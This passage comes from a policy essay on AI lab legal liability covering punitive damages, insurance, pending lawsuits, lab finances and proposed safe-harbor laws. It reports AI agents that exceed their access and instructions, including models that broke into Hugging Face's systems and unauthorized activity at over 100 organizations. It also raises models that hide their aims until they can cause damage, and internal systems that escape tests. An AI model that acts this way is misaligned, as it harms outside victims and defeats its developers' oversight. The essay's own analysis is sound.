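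Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would make labs withhold useful abilities. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, but the lab would have to pay for the damage from attacks and would collect only part of the benefit from the defence. Weil would answer this with subsidies for beneficial AI. But a general subsidy would still leave the lab with a reason to block risky requests, because the lab would keep the money even if it blocked them.

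Several companies may help cause a single injury. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host described one company that builds a model, a second that adapts it and a third that sells it. Weil answered that the victim could potentially sue all three. In many states, the victim could collect the full sum from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for non-lawyers, covers both models that do large-scale harm themselves and models that people use to do it.

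Weil accepts that some chains of causation are too long for liability. Suppose Meta published a model that helped rivals catch up, OpenAI then rushed out a product to stay ahead, and the product hurt someone. No court would make Meta pay, even though its decision had made the injury more likely. He also accepts that nobody could sue over some diffuse harms, such as AI-generated political disinformation.

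To address solvency, Weil would require labs to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models gained dangerous abilities. A lab could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the lab's investors put up enough capital. This would also give someone more cautious a say in the decision if the lab's own executives dismissed the danger.

Weil's punitive damages are a good answer in principle to Ramakrishnan's point about insolvency, but they work only if near misses happen. Ramakrishnan describes a lab choosing between a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable 1% chance of $5 trillion, either of which would bankrupt it. Ordinary strict liability gives the lab no reason to choose the less dangerous option. Under Weil's formula, juries could award damages for expected harm after a near miss, and the more profitable option would add $40 billion to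 that harm.

*Rare warnings.* The drug-trial example assumes that the near miss was certain to happen. If its chance had been only one in ten, the lab's expected cost beforehand from a $2 billion award would have been just $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the lab face the full risk, and if warnings were rarer still, it would become too large to pay. Weil says that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that sum if ten occur.

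In the 2024 interview, Weil understood the maximum insurance coverage to be about $10 billion. At that limit, covering a $5 trillion catastrophe would take 500 near misses per catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there would have to be a near miss about every two years. That rate is not absurdly high, but the kind of model that worries Weil most, one that conceals its aims until it can do serious damage, would produce very few warnings.

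A jury that believed the risk of catastrophe was 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce the punitive damages in the drug-trial case from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least a factor of ten. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails. He also says that juries' errors are acceptable if they don't consistently lean one way, because labs respond to the average award they expect. But it is hard for juries to avoid a consistent lean when the defendant is a rich company and they must imagine a disaster that never happened.

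Judges can take years to settle a new rule, while labs release new models every few months. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, so that labs change their behavior as soon as they expect to pay damages. Insurance premiums would also impose a cost from the first day of deployment. His plan depends on legislation that may not pass. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds in early 2025. The experts thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. They saw more promise in voluntary standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and they ranked mandatory audits among the least promising options. The survey took place before most of the lawsuits and federal actions of 2026, so its political forecasts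 may be out of date.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers risk their own money on their estimates, so their prices and refusals are outside evidence of how exposed labs are. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that an AI catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to mention every danger, but this warning is consistent with Weil's figure. A $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that federal agencies use in cost-benefit calculations.

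The cover that labs have bought seems to be far smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would only match the central estimate for the injury and death suits now pending against the company. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for claims. That can help a lab pay a large settlement on time, but it does not raise the limit on what victims can collect, because the money was already the lab's.

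Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion then. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital or bank that loses its cover for a chatbot's mistakes has more reason to demand that the lab promise to pay for them.

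The exclusions are better evidence that the worst outcomes are hard to price than that the average outcome is expensive. They don't show that insurers expect labs to lose most of their cases, because an insurer can cover a likely loss by charging a high premium. It has more trouble with a loss whose odds nobody knows, or with one fault in a popular model that injures thousands of customers at once, because the premiums from unaffected customers can't pay for the affected ones.

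Labs also have their own reason not to buy much cover. In Shavell's first example, the person with $30,000 could insure against the whole $100,000 loss, but 70% of the premium would cover harm they would never have had to pay for. For the $965 billion lab, full cover against the $5 trillion catastrophe would cost at least $5 billion a year, and about $4 billion of that would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shareholders who cared only about returns would oppose buying it.

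Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. This gives a company a reason to take proper care if the insurer can see how careful it is and adjust the premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover can make matters worse when the insurer can't observe care, because a fully insured company no longer risks its own assets. Shavell also warns that such requirements can keep out companies with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile, which in AI could mean start-ups.

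An insurer would need test results, incident logs and information about how the lab uses a frontier model internally to price its coverage accurately. Compulsory insurance could therefore give private companies much of the access that officials want. But an insurer has reason to examine a lab only if the lab might have to pay claims. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that insurance stops tracking risk once a safe harbor removes the liability it covers. A government that shielded labs from too many claims in exchange for its own access could lose the insurers' scrutiny.

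California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally forbids insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless the state changed that rule, insurers there would have little reason to charge for the catastrophic risks that Weil wants punitive damages to reflect.

Friedman proposes that if one lab caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier labs would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky they were. States already use a similar arrangement to protect customers of failed insurance companies. If the other labs could contribute $3 trillion, the industry would bear almost $4 billion of the $5 billion yearly cost in the earlier example. Each lab would also have a reason to watch its rivals. But a catastrophe caused by one lab's model would probably make investors abandon the others too, and much of the $3 trillion could be gone when victims needed it.

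### Who would pay for the Hugging Face break-in?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could pay for the losses from such an incident without coming close to insolvency. The harder question is who is legally responsible when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

Negligence is the most natural claim. OpenAI could hardly argue that a break-in by a model skilled at hacking was unforeseeable, so the dispute would be over whether it had confined and monitored the models carefully enough. Ramakrishnan designed his malfunction doctrine for cases like this, in which a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The doctrine would let Hugging Face reach a jury without evidence from inside OpenAI. But Hugging Face's losses would probably be staff time, outside investigators' fees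 and lost business, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act addresses that kind of loss directly, letting a victim recover the cost of responding to a break-in if it reaches $5,000 within a year. But the defendant must have intended the unauthorized access. A model is not a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended it, and the fact that the agent exceeded its instructions is evidence against that. Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, raises a similar problem.

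Courts could instead treat the agent like an employee. An employer pays for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Under that rule, the lab would pay for its agent's wrongs without proof that the lab was careless. But the rule requires that the employee committed a wrong, and under current law software can't commit one.

The answer also depends on who was running the models. If OpenAI's staff were, OpenAI could not blame a customer, and product liability would be a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold anything. If a customer had been running them, Hugging Face could sue both companies, and OpenAI would argue that the customer gave careless instructions or too much access. Any users whose private data the models exposed could sue Hugging Face for weak security, and Hugging Face could then try to recover any damages it paid from OpenAI.

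Corporate break-ins typically cost the victim a few million dollars, which would be a trivial sum for OpenAI to pay. Under Weil's proposal, the company could owe much more. Suppose Hugging Face proved $5 million in losses, and the jury decided that running the models had carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The punitive damages would be $10 million. If the jury put the chance at one in 1,000, they would be $1 billion.

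Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability is one of the remedies Shavell considered for judgment-proof companies, because an executive can still fear prison when the company has no assets left to lose. A safe harbor against civil suits would not remove that fear. If the safe harbor covered only misuse by customers, as Ball proposes, it would not protect a lab whose own staff were running the agent.

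## Is the exposure large for companies of this size?

The claims now pending would probably cost Anthropic about three days' revenue and OpenAI about a month's. Those are small sums for companies that investors value at more than $1 trillion each. A few unlikely outcomes could cost either company tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI would find such a loss harder to afford, because its operating loss is already larger than its revenue.

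### The four kinds of claim side by side

The injury and state rows of the table price only the cases against OpenAI, which faces most of them.

| Category | Paid so far | Plausible cost | Nominal maximum | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private injury suits | Nothing known from OpenAI; Google and Character Technologies settled for undisclosed sums | $50 million to $1.2 billion, with a best guess of $300 million | No cap; about $40 billion if 5,000 claimants won at the Remington average | Weak: it relies on three famous payments in other industries |
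| State actions | Nothing known from OpenAI | About $1 billion for nine states; nearly $14 billion if every state settled at Meta's rate | No cap; $1.4 trillion in the states' case against Meta | Fair for what Meta paid, weak for how OpenAI compares |
| Copyright | $1.5 billion, by Anthropic | Anthropic: almost nothing to several billion dollars, with a best guess of $500 million. OpenAI: about $1.5 billion for authors alone | $5.1 billion on the claims counted against Anthropic; $1.5 trillion if training willfully infringed 10 million registered works | The firmest, because a lab agreed to a price per book |
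| Catastrophe | Nothing | Under $200 million a year for a $5 trillion disaster; $500 million a year for a $50 billion one | Everything the lab owns | Very weak: it depends on assumed odds |

The best guesses for OpenAI add up to $2.8 billion, excluding catastrophe, for which nobody has yet sued. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law. Texas has about 31 million residents, so at half of Meta's rate, or $20 per resident, that lawsuit would add roughly $600 million and bring the total to $3.4 billion. This excludes the claims of The New York Times and the other news publishers, which are too uncertain to estimate. Anthropic's total is the $500 million for songs and books.

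### What the companies earn and own

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic includes what its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI excludes its partners' share of some sales.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

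| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Best guess for pending claims | $500 million | $3.4 billion |
| Claims in days of revenue | 3 | 31 |
| Claims as a share of valuation | 0.03% | 0.3% |

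Anthropic also has a lot of cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus in October. It then received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). That adds up to nearly $250 billion, before expenses and anything it has spent since. The copyright claims counted against it come to at most $5.1 billion, or about 2% of that total.

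However, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash it has in the bank, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing even if no one sues it.

### Whether growth outruns the claims

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors in *Bartz* was a heavy burden at the time, but at its third-quarter 2026 rate the company takes in that much revenue in about eight days. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The settlement equalled 60% of the 2025 figure.

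Claims over past copying become smaller relative to a growing company because their number is nearly fixed. An author whose book Anthropic downloaded in 2021 has one claim for that book, however large the company becomes. Injury claims can multiply as the company grows, because more users mean more people in distress who talk to a chatbot, and more agents at work mean more computers that one of them could damage. Penalties can also rise with the company's wealth, since judges consider what a defendant can afford and the EU sets its maximum fine as a percentage of revenue. Such claims also tend to arrive late. Meta, for example, reached its settlement with the states long after it had become one of the world's richest companies.

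How large such a settlement would be relative to OpenAI's revenue depends just as much on the year. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on figures that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The $12.2 billion that Meta guaranteed the states would have taken 93% of that revenue, and the full $17.1 billion would have exceeded it by about $4 billion. At the end of September, OpenAI reported roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue to investors. At that rate, it earns $12.2 billion in less than four months. If it paid over ten years, as Meta will, the yearly cost would be $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, or about 3% of annualized revenue.

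The argument that these sums are small is strongest for Anthropic. Even if Anthropic lost every copyright claim counted in the table and owed the maximum for each work, a month's revenue would cover it. But its growth is slowing, from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, so next year's revenue won't necessarily make this year's claims look trivial too.

### What the share price shows

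Investors had plenty of warning about Anthropic's legal risks. The music publishers' $3 billion suit was pending when the company reached its May valuation, as Music Business Worldwide noted at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that risks take up 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. Buyers still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's initial range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading.

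That is good evidence that investors don't expect lawsuits to ruin the company. It is weak evidence of whether they have priced the suits correctly, because the sums are too small to see in the share price. Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading to $1.75 trillion at the close, a drop about 50 times the $5.1 billion copyright maximum. Shareholders also have no reason to worry about damages beyond what the company owns, so the share price can be high even if everyone else faces a serious risk.

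### Why the burden is uneven

OpenAI faces the injury suits, most of the state suits and the largest group of copyright cases, and its operating losses exceed its revenue. Anthropic has more revenue and faces fewer plaintiffs. Google can also use its search advertising revenue to pay for its AI business's mistakes. A payout that Google could easily absorb could force OpenAI to raise more money.

The best guesses also don't show that many claims could succeed at once. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity linked to its models. If each had lost $5 million, the amount assumed earlier for Hugging Face, the total would be over $500 million. Many may have lost almost nothing, but a ruling that OpenAI had failed to confine its models properly in one break-in would help every other victim of the same failure.

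Consumer claims could multiply faster. Bernard and Hendrix report that a plaintiff filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October, the day before eight states sued. If a judge certifies the class, one judgment could cover millions of users.

Even a small chance of mass claims can add a lot to the expected cost. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that 5,000 people eventually win a total of $40 billion from OpenAI, that adds $2 billion to its expected liability, more than six times the $300 million for the suits already filed. The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption, but the chance would have to be below one in a hundred for mass claims to add less to expected liability than the existing suits.

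### Costs that damages leave out

A court order to stop selling models could cost a developer far more than damages. OpenAI would lose about $3.3 billion in revenue from a one-month halt, nearly as much as the best guess for all its pending claims. Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion.

A court order that restricted research could do more lasting harm. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's main business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Several states want limits on such research at OpenAI, but courts are unlikely to grant them. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to stop AI before a disaster happens, and in federal court a plaintiff has to show an actual or imminent injury. A lab still has to take the states' request seriously, because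 even a 1% chance of losing a year's lead over its competitors could matter more than a large fine.

Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, can weaken a company's defence as well as add to its legal bills. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the companies that warn most honestly about AI create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect companies' top lawyers to press for less candour. The labs can answer that they discussed the dangers openly and worked to reduce them. Which argument prevails probably depends on how the company responded to the warning, since a memo helps the defence if it led to a new safeguard but helps the plaintiff if a manager ignored it.

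Lawsuits also take up executives' time, which is hard to value in dollars. Altman and two of Anthropic's founders are defendants themselves, so they have to prepare testimony and may need their own lawyers.

Selling shares to the public creates another kind of claim. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover their losses if a prospectus contained a material misstatement or left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove the company was careless. Anthropic's offering covered 1.127 billion shares. If the price fell to 10% below $83 because of a danger the prospectus had concealed, claims could reach about $9.4 billion, six times the *Bartz* settlement. The company could reduce that sum by showing something else caused the fall.

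This explains some of the 90 pages, since investors have little ground to complain about a risk they read about before buying. But the same disclosures are useful to people suing over an injury. ABC News quotes Anthropic's concession that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That concession would help a plaintiff prove that the company could foresee misuse.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it does not yet face this risk, but legal uncertainty could still lead investors to value it lower. A 1% lower valuation would cost existing shareholders $12.5 billion on paper, more than three times the best guess for its pending claims. Nobody has measured how much the suits affect OpenAI's valuation, and The Straits Times does not attribute the delayed listing to them.

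### Could the lawsuits bankrupt OpenAI?

Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, argued on 15 October 2026 that bankruptcy is now a real possibility for OpenAI. It unofficially counts about 80 injury and state suits against the company and another 29 over copyright. The blog says that no lawyer who looked at the possible damages in even one or two of these suits would ignore bankruptcy. It adds that some analysts already expect OpenAI to run short of money by 2027, before accounting for legal liability.

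The number of suits is weak evidence of their cost. For example, the list of states suing OpenAI includes Pennsylvania, but the linked complaint is against Character.AI. Even if 70 of the suits were private injury claims, the best guess for that category would rise only from $300 million to about $420 million.

The blog's main comparison is with Johnson & Johnson, which faced claims that its baby powder caused cancer. A subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, and Johnson & Johnson has since agreed to a settlement of up to $5.5 billion. The company was never short of money, but it used the subsidiary's bankruptcy to try to settle tens of thousands of claims in one court. Judges rejected three such attempts, the first because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. The case therefore shows why a company that can pay might still choose bankruptcy.

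OpenAI might find it easier to show financial distress, given its losses. Bankruptcy would pause the private suits and give it a chance to settle them together. But a judge would supervise its major decisions, creditors would come ahead of shareholders, and the state suits could mostly continue, although the states could not collect their money separately. Owners of a company worth $1.25 trillion would have little reason to accept all this to avoid a bill of a few billion dollars.

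At its current valuation, OpenAI could raise $12.5 billion by selling new shares equal to 1% of the company. That would cover a settlement the size of Meta's guaranteed payment. Lawsuits could not easily bankrupt a company that can raise money on those terms.

Investors may not keep funding OpenAI on current terms. The company has completed the first $11 billion of its new funding round, about as much as its adjusted operating loss in a single quarter. Oreskovic describes the AI boom as in a period of uncertainty, partly because of a public backlash against data centres. If OpenAI's valuation fell by 90%, raising the same $12.5 billion would require new shares equal to a tenth of the company, and investors who doubted its survival might not buy them at all.

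A large verdict during a shortage of funds could bankrupt OpenAI. In California, a defendant that wants to delay payment during an appeal generally has to post a bond for one and a half times the judgment. OpenAI would need a $6 billion bond to delay paying a $4 billion verdict during an appeal, and a nervous bond company might demand cash or other assets as security. A lawsuit would be unlikely to cause the shortage by itself, since the $3.4 billion best guess for all pending claims equals only about four weeks of OpenAI's current losses.

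## Which protections have been proposed, and which claims would they remove?

The main proposals to protect labs from lawsuits cover accidents and misuse. They would not remove copyright suits or the states' consumer-protection cases, which account for about nine-tenths of the best estimate of $3.4 billion for the claims pending against OpenAI. None of the proposals is known to have become law by December 2026. Members of Congress have also drafted several bills that would make labs easier to sue, and one that would let outside inspectors examine the largest labs' records without the labs' consent.

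### How Ball's certification would work

Ball's 2025 framework is the most detailed version of the trade. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private standards bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A lab that wants protection chooses one of these bodies and applies for certification. The body checks the lab against its published safety and security standards and audits it every year.
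3. While the lab is certified, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that results from someone else's misuse of its models. The lab loses this protection if the body withdraws the certificate, and the protection never covers reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.
4. The commission reviews the private bodies periodically. It can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a lab's violations.

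Revoking a certifying body's license would end the protection of every lab it had certified. Ball intends this to stop labs from choosing the most lenient body, since a careful lab that did so could lose its protection after a careless lab certified by the same body caused a disaster.

The certifiers would oversee whole companies, because models change too often to regulate one by one. They could therefore oversee models that only a lab's staff use. But the lab would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. To gain protection for its public systems, a lab would have to open its internal ones to auditors.

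Ball limits the protection to misuse because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company that carried the call. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a lab liable for every foreseeable misuse would be liable for almost any harm. Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company for that person to sue, however small its part in the harm.

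The comparison with a phone company is only partly convincing, because labs scan users' chats, train their models to refuse some requests and ban users they consider dangerous, while a phone company doesn't listen to calls or decide which ones to connect. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries he compares to AI are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Ball's plan would not protect Alder, the hypothetical lab in the boiler accident, because asking an agent to cut a heating bill is hardly misuse. If the bakery owner had used the agent to blow up the boiler on purpose, the plan would protect Alder unless the neighbour could show that Alder was grossly negligent in releasing the agent after reading its testers' memo.

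Ball also offers weaker versions. One gives full protection only for incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the limit, the lab would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Under a $500 million limit, if criminals used a certified lab's model to attack a bank and did $400 million in damage, the lab would owe nothing. At $600 million, the bank could sue for the whole sum, though it might have to overcome the presumption. Both sides would have a strong reason to dispute the size of the loss, and Ball says the statute would have to name a neutral party to estimate it before any lawsuit.

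This limit would remove much of what a lab might want from the deal. Protection is worth most to a lab against something like a $50 billion disaster, but the lab could still be held liable for one, with at most a presumption in its favour.

Another version replaces the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. Ball thinks some labs might then decline to take part.

### Weaknesses in Ball's plan

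A statute based on Ball's plan would have to define misuse, and the definition could decide whether families can sue over suicides. Ball writes mainly about customers who harm other people, but OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. If the statute counted breaking the terms of service as misuse, certification could also block his parents' suit.

The exception for gross negligence would also keep many cases in court. No sharp line separates ordinary carelessness from gross negligence, so a plaintiff could allege the latter and, if the judge allowed the claim, demand the lab's internal records. A certified lab might win more often but still pay millions of dollars in legal fees per case.

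Competition among certifiers creates another problem, because certifiers that depend on labs for business have a reason to please them. The commission could revoke a certifier's license, but might hesitate if that would expose several careful labs to lawsuits at once. Losing the license would also cut off only the certifier's future business, so the threat would be stronger if each certifier had to post a large bond, which could also help compensate victims.

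The main published criticism of safe harbors, from van der Merwe and colleagues and from Weil and Arnold, is that they give a lab less reason to exceed the standard and its insurers less reason to examine the lab. Ball's annual audits only partly answer this criticism, because an auditor checks whether a lab meets the standard, while an insurer with money at stake would also care about dangers the standard missed.

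Ball has since put more emphasis on tort law. Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, written later the same year, aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance" and includes a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules.

### SB 813, the RISE Act and SB 3444

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model, if sued over personal injury or property damage, would have had either an affirmative defense or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, depending on the version of the bill. This protection was broader than Ball's safe harbor because it did not require misuse, so it could have applied to a user's own injury.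 But the presumption was weaker, because a plaintiff with good evidence could still win. Alder's neighbour, who has the memo, might well have won. California has not adopted this protection.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, covers mistakes an AI system makes when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses it to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model's wrong dosage, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits and a specification of how it should behave, and keep both up to date. According to NBC News, the bill would not protect developers that act recklessly or commit willful misconduct, and it would not apply to self-driving vehicles.

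The RISE Act would remove few of the claims that labs now face, because most of the people suing OpenAI either used ChatGPT without a professional or are relatives of people who did. Even the suit over a woman with epilepsy, whose parents say ChatGPT planned a cut in her medication, would fall outside the bill unless a professional was using the chatbot. Officials would get only public documents under the bill, and those need not mention an unreleased model. The bill has not become law, and Lummis is leaving the Senate in January, so another senator would have to revive it.

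Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would protect developers of frontier models from liability only for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol and transparency reports, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

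This would have the odd result that a lab could owe less for a larger disaster than for a smaller one. Suppose a lab carelessly left a weakness in its safeguards and an attacker used its model to damage Illinois hospitals. The hospitals could sue the lab for all of the damage if it came to $20 million, but if it came to $2 billion, the lab would owe nothing unless it had been reckless. In exchange for this protection, officials would get only published documents.

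SB 3444 is not known to have passed, but Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315, which requires third-party audits. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026), described it as the only one of three leading state safety laws with this requirement; the other two are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois is therefore imposing the kind of access that Ball wants to obtain in exchange for liability protection. Virginia's more cautious law only requires officials to study whether licensed private verifiers would work.

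### Federal bills that would override state law

A federal statute could block state AI rules without affecting lawsuits by injured people, and the main bills in Congress seem to take that approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, meaning what a developer does before deploying one. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims, as well as laws on copyright and consumer privacy. It would therefore relieve a lab of some state regulation but almost none of the claims priced so far.

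In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns part of the draft into a bill. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million a day, so a lab that refused access for a year could owe $365 million.

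The bill would also displace the disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but it would not lighten the penalties. If the FRONTIER Act required a report of Alder's accident, reporting it 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less clear than the June draft about tort claims. Its preemption section bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations on developers in those three areas. The section exempts generally applicable laws but doesn't mention tort. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked patients' injury suits. A lab could therefore argue that a jury verdict against it for failing to warn the public about a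 catastrophic risk imposes a new disclosure requirement. That argument should usually fail because negligence law applies to everyone, and even if it succeeded, it would not block a claim that the lab released a dangerous model. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the June draft's protection for common-law claims.

The bill's immunity from lawsuits goes to the verifiers. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost property in the disaster could not sue the verifier for it. This immunity should make verifiers easier to recruit, but it also gives them less to lose from a careless assessment.

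Labs would get some protection from government restrictions. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a first order would last at most 45 days, and no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. This may be worth more to a lab than protection from injury suits, since a month without sales would cost OpenAI 11 times the best guess at the cost of its private injury cases.

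LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Private evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce. These thresholds limit officials' power over models and do not directly affect what victims can claim. The draft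 would also preempt some state AI laws, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether that would affect tort suits.

The administration would go further than either representative. According to The Fulcrum's summary, a White House framework for legislation recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If Congress adopted that without conditions, labs would get the main benefit of Ball's plan without being certified, and would have little reason to seek certification.

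### How much exposure the proposals would cover

The table shows what each proposal would do to five kinds of claim against a lab. "Weakens" means the plaintiff could still win but would find it harder.

| Proposal | User's own injury | Injury from someone else's misuse | State penalties | Copyright | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, full safe harbor | No change, unless it counts as misuse | Removes | No change | No change | Removes if misuse caused it |
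| Ball, $500 million limit | No change, unless it counts as misuse | Removes below the limit | No change | No change | Weakens or leaves in place |
| Ball, presumption only | Weakens | Weakens | No change | No change | Weakens |
| SB 813 | Weakens | Weakens | No change | No change | Weakens |
| RISE Act | Removes for errors in professional use | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| SB 3444 | No change | No change below its thresholds | No change | No change | Removes under Illinois law |
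| White House framework | No change | Removes | Blocks some AI rules, keeps consumer law | No change | Removes if misuse caused it |
| June House draft | No change | No change | Blocks laws on model development for three years | No change | No change |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably no change | Probably no change | Replaces some state safety duties with federal ones | No change | Protects verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft | Unknown | Unknown | Blocks some AI laws | Unknown | Unknown |

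No proposal is known to affect copyright claims, which account for all of Anthropic's estimated $500 million liability and about $1.5 billion of OpenAI's $3.4 billion. The protections listed under state penalties would also give less relief than they appear to, because they cover statutes written for AI, which carry small fines. The ten state suits, estimated at about $1.6 billion, rely mainly on consumer-protection law.

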